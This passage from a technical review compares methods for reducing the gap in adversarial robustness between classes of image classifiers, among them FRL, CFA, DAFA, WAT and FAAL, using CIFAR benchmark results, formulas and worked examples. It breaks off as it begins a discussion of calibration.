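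Part of that growth is unavoidable, because classes can't differ much when the average is 3.5%. The results for individual classes are more informative. These are for ResNet-50, attacked at 16/255 with a single gradient step:

| Robust accuracy (%) | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 |
| Trained at 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 |

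Stronger training reduced the network's robust accuracy on cats and deer by about 4 points. The wide class also loses robust accuracy in the worked example with two spreads, so the simple model may describe the move from weak to strong adversarial training better than the move from none to some. However, single-step attacks are weak and Ma and colleagues reported no error bars, so these losses need checking with a stronger attack and several training runs.

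Ma and colleagues also proved that, in a linear model where the less robust class is at least as spread out as the other, the variance of robust accuracy across classes grows with the training radius. Another of their theorems compares adversarial with ordinary training when the spreads are equal. Hu and colleagues found serious errors in the proof of this second theorem, including an inequality that fails for small radii, but the errors don't affect the measurements.

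### Is the gap only a by-product of lower accuracy?

If it were, adversarial training might simply multiply every class's clean error by the same factor, as the results for cats and cars suggested. The theory shows that the gap can grow without this, but not what happens in CIFAR-10.

Xu and colleagues' results for all classes provide a partial test. Their standard ResNet-18 had nearly the same clean error on horses (5.2%) and deer (6.1%), and the difference could be sampling noise. After adversarial training, the error rose to 9.8% on horses and 20.8% on deer. If both had grown by the average factor of about 2.8, they would have reached roughly 15% and 17%. Their larger network shows the same pattern. Its error rose from 4.6% to 9.4% on horses and from 6.2% to 17.4% on deer.

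This shows that adversarial training does not multiply every class's error by the same factor, and that a class's difficulty for a standard model only partly predicts how much accuracy it will lose. But a standard model with equally low average accuracy might also do much worse on deer than on horses, so the matched comparison is still needed.

### What the linear models leave unexplained

A class's variance may be the wrong measure of its difficulty in deep networks. *DAFA: Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial Training* (2024) compared each class's accuracy with its variance and with its average distance from the other classes.

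 Classes close to the others tended to have lower accuracy, but accuracy showed no apparent correlation with variance.

The two-class models could not have revealed this, because each class is equally far from the other. The finding counts against spread as the explanation for cats, but not against the broader idea that attacks hurt most where classes nearly overlap. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) similarly argues that some classes are closer in meaning than others, that networks confuse the close ones more often, and that standard adversarial training ignores this when it averages the loss over all examples. Both accounts fit the fact that networks often mistake cats for dogs. Neither correlation shows what would happen to a class if only its distance from the others changed.

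Linear models also miss part of what makes deep networks fragile. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) points out that ordinary training produces a robust classifier in some linear settings, which doesn't happen with real networks. The paper instead analyses a two-layer network and proves that it becomes robust under adversarial training but not under ordinary training. Extending the class-gap theory beyond two classes is hard even for linear models, because there is no simple formula for the probability that a point falls in the region assigned to each class. Hu and colleagues also leave open what happens when classes differ in both spread and frequency.

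The assumption of unlimited data may matter most, because it makes training and test accuracy identical, whereas real networks can have a large robust generalisation gap. If a network classifies almost all its training images correctly under attack, its accuracy on them barely differs between classes, so a large difference on test images must come from some classes generalising worse than others. A decision boundary that lowers one class's accuracy to raise another's would do so on the training images too. Measuring each class's robust accuracy on both sets, at several points during training, would show how much of the class gap each explanation accounts for.

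## Does giving weak classes more weight or a different attack strength help?

Treating weak classes differently usually helps. On CIFAR-10, it has raised robust accuracy on the worst class from about 21% to about 31%, with little loss in average accuracy. But researchers disagree about whether a weak class needs a stronger or a weaker attack during training, and one method's robustness gain disappeared under a better test attack.

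Giving the weakest class more weight in the loss achieves little on its own. When Xu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, worst-class robust error fell only from 82.7% to 80.1%, while average clean error rose from 15.5% to 19.2%. Their method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), splits robust error into clean error and boundary error, as TRADES does, and handles each separately for every class.

### Fair Robust Learning

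FRL limits how far any class may fall behind the average. For every class i, it requires

$$R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f,i)-R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f)\le\tau_1,\qquad R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f,i)-R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)\le\tau_2$$

Here R(f, i) is the error on class i, R(f) is the average error, and τ₁ and τ₂ are tolerances, which Xu and colleagues set to 5 or 7 percentage points.

The procedure starts from a network that has already been through adversarial training. Xu and colleagues set aside 300 training images per class for validation and gave each class two multipliers, one for clean error and one for boundary error, all starting at zero. In each round, the program measures both errors on the validation images and updates the multipliers. The rule for clean error is

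$$\phi^i_{\mathrm{nat}} \leftarrow \phi^i_{\mathrm{nat}} + \alpha_1\big(R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f,i)-R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f)-\tau_1\big)$$

Suppose a class has a clean error of 33.8%, the average is 15.5% and the tolerance is 5 points. The class exceeds its 20.5% limit by 13.3 points, so its multiplier rises in proportion to that excess. The network then trains further with the multipliers as extra loss weights, and the cycle repeats. A class that comes back within its limit gradually loses its extra weight.

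This version is called Reweight. A second version, Remargin, enlarges the class's perturbation radius instead of changing the weight on its boundary error. The enlargement factor grows with that error. Xu and colleagues capped the radius at 16/255, twice the usual value, because very large perturbations reduce clean accuracy. They also combined the two versions. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with tolerances of 5 points.

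| Error (%) | PGD training | Reweight | Remargin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, average | 15.5 | 16.0 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Clean, worst class | 33.8 | 22.5 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Boundary, worst class | 55.9 | 54.2 | 50.6 | 44.5 |
| Robust, average | 56.4 | 57.6 | 51.9 | 52.7 |
| Robust, worst class | 82.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 69.5 |

Reweight reduced clean error on the worst class the most but barely reduced boundary error. The combination reduced worst-class robust error by 13.2 points and average robust error by 3.7 points, but raised average clean error by 1.5 points.

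Larger radii increase robustness but reduce clean accuracy, as a heavier TRADES weight does, so the lower average robust error is unremarkable in itself. In the same experiments, TRADES with a weight of 6 had an even lower average robust error, 49.3%, with a clean error of 19.6%. But its worst-class robust error was 77.6%, so FRL helped the weakest class more than this tradeoff explains.

None of the three versions met the 5-point limits on test images. With the combination, the worst class's clean error was still 9.8 points above the average, and its boundary error was 8.8 points above. On SVHN, the combination lowered worst-class robust error from 73.7% to 64.0% and average clean error from 9.4% to 7.7%.

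### More weight on boundary error can backfire

To find out why Reweight left boundary error nearly unchanged, Xu and colleagues raised the weight on boundary error for one CIFAR-10 class, deer, in steps up to 4.5 times that of the other classes. The boundary error on deer fell, but the clean error rose.

The definition of boundary error makes this possible. An image near the decision boundary counts towards boundary error only while the model labels it correctly without an attack. If the boundary moves past the image, the model mislabels it even without an attack, so it counts towards clean error instead. The attack no longer causes the mistake, but the deer class is no more robust than before.

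When Xu and colleagues instead enlarged the perturbation radius for deer, up to 2.5 times the original, boundary and robust error fell without a rise in clean error, so they added Remargin. The ablation covers a single class and a PGD attack, but later work supports its negative result on reweighting. *DAFA* reports that a heavier robustness term for the worst class lowered average clean accuracy without making that class more robust, and that an earlier team had found the same.

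### Weaker attacks for weak classes

Wei and colleagues' earlier method, class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (*CFA*, 2023), is based on the observation that different classes do best with different training settings. Unlike Remargin, it gives a class with low robust accuracy a smaller perturbation radius. It also puts less weight on the robustness term for that class, and adjusts both settings during training.

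CFA also changes weight averaging, a common technique that keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the averaged network at the end. CFA leaves out of the average any version of the network that does too badly on its worst class, as measured on a validation set of 2% of the training images.

Balance adversarial training (BAT) also weakens the attack on weak classes, but adjusts it separately for each image. Sun, Xu and colleagues (*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, 2022) argued that ordinary adversarial training is unbalanced in two ways. Some classes are easier to attack than others, which they call a source-class fairness problem. Successful attacks also make the model predict some classes more often than others, which they call a target-class fairness problem. The classes most often predicted by mistake also tended to have low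 robust accuracy.

To even out the difficulty, BAT runs PGD for up to ten steps but stops as soon as the network mislabels the image. The network learns to give the correct label to the last version it labelled correctly, and to give similar outputs for the first version it mislabelled and the clean image. The network usually mislabels cats after only a few steps, so it trains on mildly perturbed cats and more heavily perturbed cars.

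To even out the targets, BAT adds a penalty that pushes the network's confidences on both versions towards equal values for all classes. When Sun and colleagues removed this penalty, worst-class robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.3% to 73.9%. Keeping the penalty but replacing the early-stopped examples in the main loss with clean images and full ten-step attacks raised worst-class robust error to 77.7% and worst-class clean error from 25.9% to 40.8%. Stopping the attack early therefore seems to matter more than balancing the targets.

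### Taking weight from similar classes

FRL and CFA adjust the training for each class based on how well the network does on it, without considering which other classes it resembles. Lee and colleagues, who developed distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), thought these resemblances were the source of the problem. Under attack, a network mostly mistakes cats for other animals, so making it worse at recognizing trucks should do little to help it recognize cats.

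They tested this by training networks on five CIFAR-10 classes at a time. Cats were the least accurate class when the other four were animals, but the most accurate when the others were planes, ships, trucks and cars, even though the cat images were the same. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between accuracy and distance, because the experiment showed that changing a class's neighbours changed its difficulty.

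An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Removing birds, cats, deer and dogs from CIFAR-10 and retraining cut worst-class robust error from 81.2% to 49.3%, while removing cars, frogs, ships and trucks instead left it almost unchanged at 80.5%. Since removing the easy classes barely helps the weakest class, restraining them during training probably can't help much either.

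DAFA moves weight from easier classes to harder ones in proportion to their similarity. Let p_i(j) be the average confidence that the network gives to class j on adversarial images of class i. The training weight of class i is then

$$W_i = 1+\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\begin{cases}\;\;\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j) & \text{if } i \text{ is harder than } j\\ -p_j(i)\,p_i(i) & \text{if } i \text{ is easier than } j\end{cases}$$

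A class is harder if the network has less confidence in its correct label, and λ sets the overall strength.

As an invented example, suppose the network's average confidence on cat images is 0.20 for "dog" and 0.02 for "car", and its confidence in the correct label is 0.50 on dogs and 0.75 on cars. With λ = 1, a weight of 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 moves from dogs to cats, but only 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015 moves from cars to cats. If the transfers from all classes brought the cat weight to 1.2, DAFA would multiply the classification loss on cats by 1.2 and raise their attack radius from 8/255 to 9.6/255.

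### Which gains survive a stronger test attack?

FRL's published results use only PGD. The main results for BAT use 20-step PGD, and Sun and colleagues report their AutoAttack results in a supplement. Wei and colleagues used AutoAttack for CFA. Lee and colleagues used adaptive auto attack, a different method that chooses its starting points adaptively and drops images it is unlikely to attack successfully.

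Even under PGD, FRL's gain varies between studies. Sun and colleagues reran the combined version with 5-point tolerances and measured a worst-class robust error of 80.6%, while Xu and colleagues had reported 69.5%. The class has 1,000 test images, so sampling noise can't explain the 11-point difference. With 7-point tolerances, Sun and colleagues measured 76.2%, so the result may vary a lot between training runs.

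Lee and colleagues tested all four methods on CIFAR-10 with their stronger attack. Their TRADES baseline had an average robust accuracy of 49.8% and a worst-class robust accuracy of 21.3%. FRL raised worst-class accuracy to 25.8%, but its average was 44.7%. That average may be lower partly because FRL started from a ready-made network from Xu and colleagues rather than the TRADES baseline. CFA improved both figures, to 27.6% for the worst class and 50.8% on average. DAFA had the highest worst-class accuracy, 30.5%, with an average of 49.1%.

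BAT's worst-class robust accuracy was 17.8%, below the baseline, and its average robust accuracy was 45.9%. But its average clean accuracy was 87.2%, five points above the baseline, and its worst-class clean accuracy rose from 65.7% to 74.0%. Training against a weaker attack would be expected to give roughly these results. The push towards equal confidences might also make PGD less effective without making the network more robust, though nobody has shown that it does so here.

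The comparison may be somewhat unfair to BAT. Lee and colleagues kept each method's own training schedule, so they measured BAT about 50 epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, but measured the baseline within ten epochs of that cut. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy often declines between those points. BAT's gains in clean accuracy are credible, but its gains in robust accuracy remain doubtful until someone tests it at its best checkpoint with a strong attack.

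On CIFAR-100, none of these methods clearly helped the worst class. DAFA raised that class's robust accuracy from 1.3% to 2.3%, which is one more image out of 100. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports a similarly low 2% for CFA on the worst class, compared with an average of 24.6%.

### How can opposite changes both report gains?

The four methods change the training of a weak class in different ways:

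| Method | Loss | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| FRL, combined | More weight on clean and boundary error | Larger radius |
| CFA | Lighter robustness term | Smaller radius |
| BAT | Same weight, with a penalty on unequal confidences | Stops earlier |
| DAFA | More weight on classification loss | Larger radius |

In a simple model, training with a larger attack radius on one class lowers that class's clean error and raises the other's. Lee and colleagues considered two classes with equal spreads and used a different attack radius for each during training. The attack shifts both centres inwards, and the best boundary lies halfway between the shifted centres, so it moves away from the class with the larger radius. With centres at +1 and −1, standard deviations of 1, and radii of 0.5 for the positive class and 0.25 for the negative one, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.125. Clean error falls from 15.9%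 to 13.0% on the positive class and rises from 15.9% to 19.1% on the negative one.

In this model, the boundary depends only on the difference between the radii, so radii of 0.25 and 0 would give exactly the same boundary. Lee and colleagues found, as predicted, that in networks that separated birds from cats, the class with the larger training radius had higher clean and robust accuracy.

By this reasoning, CFA's smaller radius should hurt the weak class. But in real networks, the size of the radius may have an effect of its own. A network may fail to learn a hard class at the full radius and do better at a smaller one. The model leaves out this effect because it assumes the best possible classifier. A weak class's nearest neighbours are also often weak. CFA shrinks the radius for both cats and dogs, so the difference between their radii, which is harmful in the model, may stay small.

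Timing could also explain some of the conflict. According to Wei and colleagues, a larger radius for hard classes doesn't raise the best robustness those classes reach, but reduces the overfitting that sets in later. This fits FRL, which continues to train a finished network. It fits DAFA less well, because the larger radius still helped when Lee and colleagues measured their networks soon after the learning rate fell, with little time to overfit.

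Changing the attack radius didn't help very much. In DAFA, changing only the radius raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% to 23.6%, while changing only the loss weights raised it to 28.1%. The radius change added a similar amount, 2 to 3 points, in two other architectures, so the effect is probably real, but it is small enough for other parts of a method to hide it. For example, CFA was tested with weight averaging, which often improves robustness by itself. When Lee and colleagues added weight averaging to DAFA, its average robust accuracy was comparable to CFA's and its worst-class accuracy was much higher.

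The best-supported conclusion is that extra weight on the classification loss of weak classes helps, particularly when that weight is taken from similar classes. The evidence on attack radius is more limited, but it leans towards a larger radius for weak classes. A proper test would raise and lower only the weak class's radius, keeping the loss weights, schedule and weight averaging the same in every run.

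### Validation data and tuning

FRL holds out 3,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation, or 300 per class. CFA holds out 1,000, or 100 per class, so its measurements are noisier. Both schemes would be hard to apply to CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. Holding out 300 of them, as FRL does, would use up more than half, and holding out 2% of them, as CFA does, would give only ten validation images per class.

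DAFA and BAT need no validation set. DAFA computes its weights once, after 70 of 110 epochs, from outputs that training already produces. The timing of this step matters little, since worst-class robust accuracy stayed between 29% and 31% when Lee and colleagues varied the timing from 10 to 90 epochs.

The strength λ matters more. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 increased worst-class robust accuracy from 30.5% to 32.0%, but reduced worst-class clean accuracy from 67.9% to 64.5%, slightly below the TRADES baseline. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much clean accuracy the weakest class should lose in exchange for robustness. FRL requires more such choices, including two tolerances, the update rates and the cap on the radius. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* argues that most such methods set class weights by rules of thumb, with no guarantee that the weights are optimal.

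## Do worst-class objectives, soft labels and methods for imbalanced data do better?

Worst-class objectives, soft labels and methods for imbalanced data do somewhat better on CIFAR-10. Two of these methods bring the worst class to about 34% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with about 21% for TRADES. DAFA reaches about 31% under a similar attack.

### Training for the worst class

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average loss, so good results on cars can make up for bad ones on cats. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, minimised the largest class loss instead:

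$$\min_f\ \max_{0\le k\le K} R_k(f)$$

R_k is the robust loss on class k, and R_0 is the average over all K classes. The average can't exceed the largest class loss, so including it doesn't change the objective, but it gives the training algorithm one more term to weight.

Setting the weights by hand is difficult. When Li and Liu raised the weight of the weakest class from 0.05 to 0.15 (equal weights would be 0.1), its robust accuracy rose a lot and the average barely fell. Raising the weight further to 0.25 lowered both worst-class and average accuracy. WAT therefore uses Hedge, an algorithm from the theory of repeated games, to adjust the weights after every epoch:

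$$w_k \propto \exp\Big(\eta\sum_{i} L_k^{\mathrm{val}}(f^i)\Big)$$

The sum is the total loss of class k on validation images over all earlier epochs. If the loss is 0.5 higher on cats than on cars in every epoch and η is 0.1, then after 40 epochs cats have e², or about 7.4, times the weight of cars. The ratio shrinks only when the loss on cats falls below the loss on cars.

Raising the setting η from 0.01 to 0.5 increased worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.6% to 31.1% but reduced average accuracy from 47.7% to 44.0%.

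Li and Liu also proved a bound on the worst-class loss, but the bound uses the best epoch for each class separately. It therefore doesn't guarantee that any single network does well on all classes.

Fairness-aware adversarial learning (FAAL), the method of *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, sets new weights for every batch and needs no validation set. After generating the adversarial examples, the program finds the class weights that make the loss on the batch as large as possible, within a limit:

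$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w:\ \mathrm{KL}(U,\,w)\le\tau}\ \sum_{c} w_c\,\ell_c$$

The loss on class c is ℓ_c, U stands for equal weights, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The objective is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, or training for the worst of a set of possible data distributions. Without the limit τ, the class with the largest loss would get all the weight, and earlier research found that this often does no better than ordinary adversarial training. With ten classes and the usual τ of 0.5, one class can get roughly half the weight.

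A batch of 128 has about 13 images of each CIFAR-10 class and only about one of each CIFAR-100 class, so the weights computed from it must be noisy, especially on CIFAR-100.

FAAL can also improve a trained network quickly. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised the worst-class accuracy of a PGD-trained WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack from 24.4% to 35.7%, while average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.8%. FRL needed 80 epochs to reach 33.1%, with an average of 47.0%. But when fine-tuning started from a TRADES network, both methods reached about 35%. Two epochs leave little time to learn new features, so the fine-tuning probably works mainly by moving the boundaries between classes.

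Class-optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), from *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, also optimises over class distributions. It had higher worst-class robust accuracy than every method it was compared with under PGD, AutoAttack and CW (a gradient attack with a different loss), though WAT had a slightly higher average. BAT was close to CODAT under PGD but well below it under the other two attacks, which strengthens the earlier doubts about BAT's robustness.

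### Penalising concentrated mistakes

A class weight treats all mistakes on cats alike, whether the network calls them dogs or cars. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, worked with the full confusion matrix. An invented example for cats, dogs and cars under attack is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

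Each column is a true class and each row is a predicted class, in the order cat, dog, car. The network misclassifies half the cats as dogs and a tenth as cars. The matrix records only mistakes, so its diagonal is zero and each column adds up to that class's error, which is 60% for cats, 40% for dogs and 10% for cars. The largest column sum, written ‖C‖₁, is the worst-class error.

The spectral norm, ‖C‖₂, is the greatest length that a vector of length 1 can have after the matrix multiplies it. Here the matrix turns the vector with all its weight on cats into (0, 0.5, 0.1), which has a length of 0.51. No other vector of length 1 gives a longer result, so the spectral norm is 0.51.

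Now suppose the error rates are 40% for cats, 40% for dogs and 30% for cars, which leaves the average unchanged. If the network labels 30% of cats as dogs and 10% as cars, and labels all the misclassified dogs and cars as cats, the norm is still 0.50. If it labels the misclassified cars as dogs instead, the norm falls to 0.43. The spectral norm therefore measures how concentrated the mistakes are, both in particular true classes and in particular predicted labels.

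Jin and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|C_{\mathrm{test}}\|_1 \le \nu\,\|C_{\mathrm{train}}^{\gamma}\|_2 + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2K}{(m-8K)\gamma^2}\Big[\Phi+\ln\frac{nm}{\delta}\Big]}\right)$$

The training matrix also counts correct answers with a margin below γ as errors. The smallest of the K classes has m training images, the network has n layers, and Φ grows with the size of its weights. The factor ν converts one norm into the other. In a million random ten-class matrices, ν never exceeded 1.16, but it can be larger. If one class had a 60% error rate spread evenly over nine wrong labels and the other classes had no errors, the spectral norm would be only 0.2, so ν would have to be 3.

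The proof covers plain fully connected networks and l2 attacks. In the bound, Φ multiplies together the squared weight norms of all the layers, which usually makes such bounds too large to be informative for deep networks. The bound is a reason to try reducing the spectral norm, but whether doing so helps has to be judged from the experiments.

Counts of mistakes have no useful gradient, so training replaces each cell of the matrix with the average loss on the images in it. It then weights each cell by how much the spectral norm would rise if the cell grew. In the example, those weights are 0.98 for cats called dogs, 0.20 for cats called cars and zero elsewhere. The method is still reweighting, but it weights pairs of classes.

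Jin and colleagues also found that the weakest class on the training images can differ from the weakest on the test images, and that fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL increased the mismatch between the two sets. Weights based on training performance can therefore favour the wrong class. This problem applies more to FAAL than to FRL and WAT, which use validation images.

### Softer labels for easy classes

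Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, changed the labels instead of the weights. Label smoothing trains the network towards less than full confidence. With a coefficient of 0.2, the target is 80% for the correct class, and the other classes share the remaining 20%.

They compared this uniform smoothing with a coefficient of 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. Average robust accuracy hardly changed, from 52.1% to 52.4%.

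A two-class calculation shows why this narrows the gap. If an image is equally likely to belong to either class, the target for the hard class is 95% half the time and 35% the other half, so the network learns to give that class 65% and chooses it. It will choose the hard class for any image with at least a 25% chance of belonging to it. Weighting the hard class three times as heavily would move the boundary to the same place. With ten classes, the smoothing is spread over nine wrong labels, which raises the threshold between a hard and an easy class to about 39%.

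The full method, anti-bias soft label distillation, trains a small student network on the outputs of a larger robust teacher. It divides the teacher's scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. With two classes whose scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. Classes on which the student has above-average error get lower temperatures, which make their labels sharper.

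If a teacher ranks "dog" above "cat" for a cat image, sharpening increases the probability given to "dog". The supporting theorem assumes that the teacher always ranks the correct class first, which is least likely for the hardest classes.

### Softer labels for hard images

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite for individual images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks got them wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised average robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7% and left clean accuracy unchanged.

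Their explanation is that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorising them. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest images could reach 100% robust accuracy on them, while a network that had never seen them scored 0%. Part of this gap is expected, because they chose images that networks fail on. More convincingly, ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.6% clean accuracy, but adversarial training on them gave 8.7% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing. Adversarial training on the 10,000 easiest images gave 39.6% robust accuracy.

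Smoothing the labels of the hard images gave about as much robustness as removing those images and reduced clean accuracy less. The final method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

These comparisons divide images by difficulty rather than by class, so they don't show whether the weak classes improve. Many of the hard images are probably of cats. If so, this method softens labels most in the classes where Zhao and colleagues sharpen them, and it could raise average robustness while lowering robustness on cats. Accuracy by class, before and after smoothing, would show whether the weak classes improve.

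### How the methods compare on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracies in percent, with attacks limited to 8/255. No network was trained with a teacher, and only the last two used extra data. The final column is the mean robust accuracy of all classes except the worst, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Method | Network | Checkpoint | Clean, average | Clean, worst | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst | AutoAttack, other nine |
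|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | Same procedure for all | 82.1 | 64.6 | 48.6 | 21.7 | 51.6 |
| FRL, Reweight | ResNet-18 | Same procedure for all | 81.8 | 69.2 | 46.1 | 25.4 | 48.4 |
| FRL, combined | ResNet-18 | Same procedure for all | 80.7 | 71.4 | 45.9 | 26.1 | 48.1 |
| Cost-sensitive learning | ResNet-18 | Same procedure for all | 76.3 | 67.1 | 40.3 | 29.2 | 41.6 |
| WAT | ResNet-18 | Same procedure for all | 81.0 | 69.5 | 46.0 | 30.1 | 47.8 |
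| TRADES | PreAct-ResNet-18 | Best AutoAttack result | 82.5 | 66.1 | 49.1 | 20.7 | 52.2 |
| CFA with TRADES | PreAct-ResNet-18 | Best AutoAttack result | 80.4 | 66.2 | 50.1 | 26.5 | 52.7 |
| WAT | PreAct-ResNet-18 | Best AutoAttack result | 80.4 | 66.0 | 46.2 | 30.7 | 47.9 |
| FAAL with TRADES | PreAct-ResNet-18 | Best AutoAttack result | 81.6 | 68.9 | 48.5 | 33.6 | 50.1 |
| Confusional spectral | PreAct-ResNet-18 | Unclear | 82.9 | 69.7 | 49.7 | 34.9 | 51.4 |
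| PGD-type training, published model | WRN-28-10, 1 million generated images | As published | 88.6 | 75.4 | 61.0 | 33.8 | 64.1 |
| The same, with confusional spectral fine-tuning | WRN-28-10, 1 million generated images | Within 2 epochs | 88.2 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 37.8 | 63.1 |

The ResNet-18 rows come from Li and Liu, the next four from *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* and the last three from Jin and colleagues. If the "best AutoAttack result" means the best on the test images, those figures are slightly too favorable.

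The table omits DAFA and BAT because their comparable results use adaptive auto attack, which may be slightly stronger or weaker than the attack used in the table. It omits anti-bias distillation because a robust teacher would improve the student even without the class temperatures. It also omits results that use only PGD, come from long-tailed data or lack a worst-class figure.

Every method in the table raised accuracy on the worst class, so none narrowed the gap only by lowering accuracy on the other classes. But their effect on those classes varied a lot. Cost-sensitive learning, which Benz and colleagues had tried, gained 7.5 points on the worst class and lost 10 on the other nine, so more than half of the narrowing came from the other classes getting worse. It also had by far the smallest variance between classes under the CW attack, which shows that variance is a misleading measure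 of success.

WAT raised accuracy on the worst class by 8 to 10 points and lowered it on the others by about 4, so the worst class's gain accounts for roughly 70% of the narrowing of the gap between them. That share is about 86% for FAAL and 95% for confusional spectral regularisation. CFA did not lower accuracy on the other classes, but its worst class gained less than 6 points. Compared with its own baseline, DAFA gained 9 points on the worst class and lost just under 2 on the others.

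These figures probably understate how much accuracy FAAL and CFA lose, because both benefited from weight averaging. The averages also don't show which of the other nine classes lost accuracy.

The ranking at the top is uncertain. With 1,000 test images, a worst-class accuracy of 34% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the lead of confusional spectral regularisation over FAAL could be noise. Jin and colleagues' baseline figures also match the earlier FAAL results to the last digit, which suggests that they copied the figures instead of retraining the networks.

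More data and a larger network mainly helped classes other than the worst one. The published WRN-28-10's average accuracy was 12 points higher than the small FAAL network's, but its worst-class accuracy was nearly the same. Fine-tuning then raised worst-class accuracy by 4 points and lowered accuracy on the other classes by 1 point.

On CIFAR-100, FAAL and WAT reached 3% on the worst class and confusional spectral regularisation 4%, compared with 1% for TRADES, a difference of two or three images. Li and Liu's combined score, the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy, exaggerates such small changes. FRL's gain from 1% to 2% on CIFAR-100 under CW scored 0.90, while WAT's gain from 21.7% to 30.1% on CIFAR-10 scored 0.33.

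### When some classes have few training images

The methods above mainly address differences in difficulty between classes of equal size. In long-tailed data, a few classes contain most of the images, and adversarial training also tends to shift the decision boundary towards the rare classes.

The most common remedy is balanced softmax loss, which builds class sizes into the predicted probabilities during training:

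$$p_c=\frac{n_c\,e^{z_c}}{\sum_j n_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

Here n_c is the number of training images in class c, and z_c is the network's raw score for that class. During training, the factor n_c gives a class with 5,000 images a 50-fold advantage over one with 100, so the network must learn higher scores for the rare class to fit its labels. Predictions at test time leave out n_c but still use these higher scores.

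RoBal combines this loss with class-specific margins and other changes, though its ablations suggest that the loss accounts for most of the improvement. AT-BSL keeps the loss and adds data augmentation. TAET instead trains in two stages, first to stabilise the network and then adversarially to even out performance across classes.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, added class-specific attack radii to these methods. Their method, RobustLT, gives rare classes a larger radius, which pushes the boundary back towards the common classes:

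$$\epsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon+\alpha\,\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\ln K_{y'}}}$$

K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, and P(y) is the share of images in class y. The average radius over all training images stays at ε. Suppose there are ten classes, each smaller than the last by the same factor, and the largest is 50 times the size of the smallest. With ε = 8/255 and α = 0.5, the radius ranges from 4/255 for the most common class to about 16/255 for the rarest. RobustLT also gradually raises all radii from zero early in training.

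Zhang and colleagues compared it with CFA, DAFA and UDR. UDR is a general robustness method that doesn't treat classes differently. The table shows the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 under PGD on the rarest 80% of classes in a long-tailed CIFAR-100, where the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest.

| Base method (%) | Alone | With UDR | With CFA | With DAFA | With RobustLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
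| PGD training | 13.3 | 15.0 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| RoBal | 15.3 | 18.3 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| AT-BSL | 18.8 | 22.5 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 23.3 |
| TAET | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 18.0 |

RobustLT did best in every row, with gains of 3 to 5 points, and Zhang and colleagues also report gains under AutoAttack. Much of the improvement may have little to do with class balance, because UDR achieved more than half of each gain without favouring any class. CFA and DAFA helped about equally, although CFA shrinks the radius for weak classes and DAFA enlarges it. The balanced loss has clearer support. AT-BSL alone beat PGD training with RobustLT, although its data augmentation may account for part of the difference.

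## Are adversarially trained classifiers overconfident or underconfident?

On clean images, most classifiers trained against l-infinity attacks are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies. Standard networks are usually overconfident. But some researchers report that adversarial training improves calibration, while others report that it worsens it. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers define overconfidence differently and compare against different standard models.

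### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. The classifier is calibrated if 70% of its predictions at 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the confidence bands B₁ to B_S, weighting each band by its share of all N predictions:

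$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

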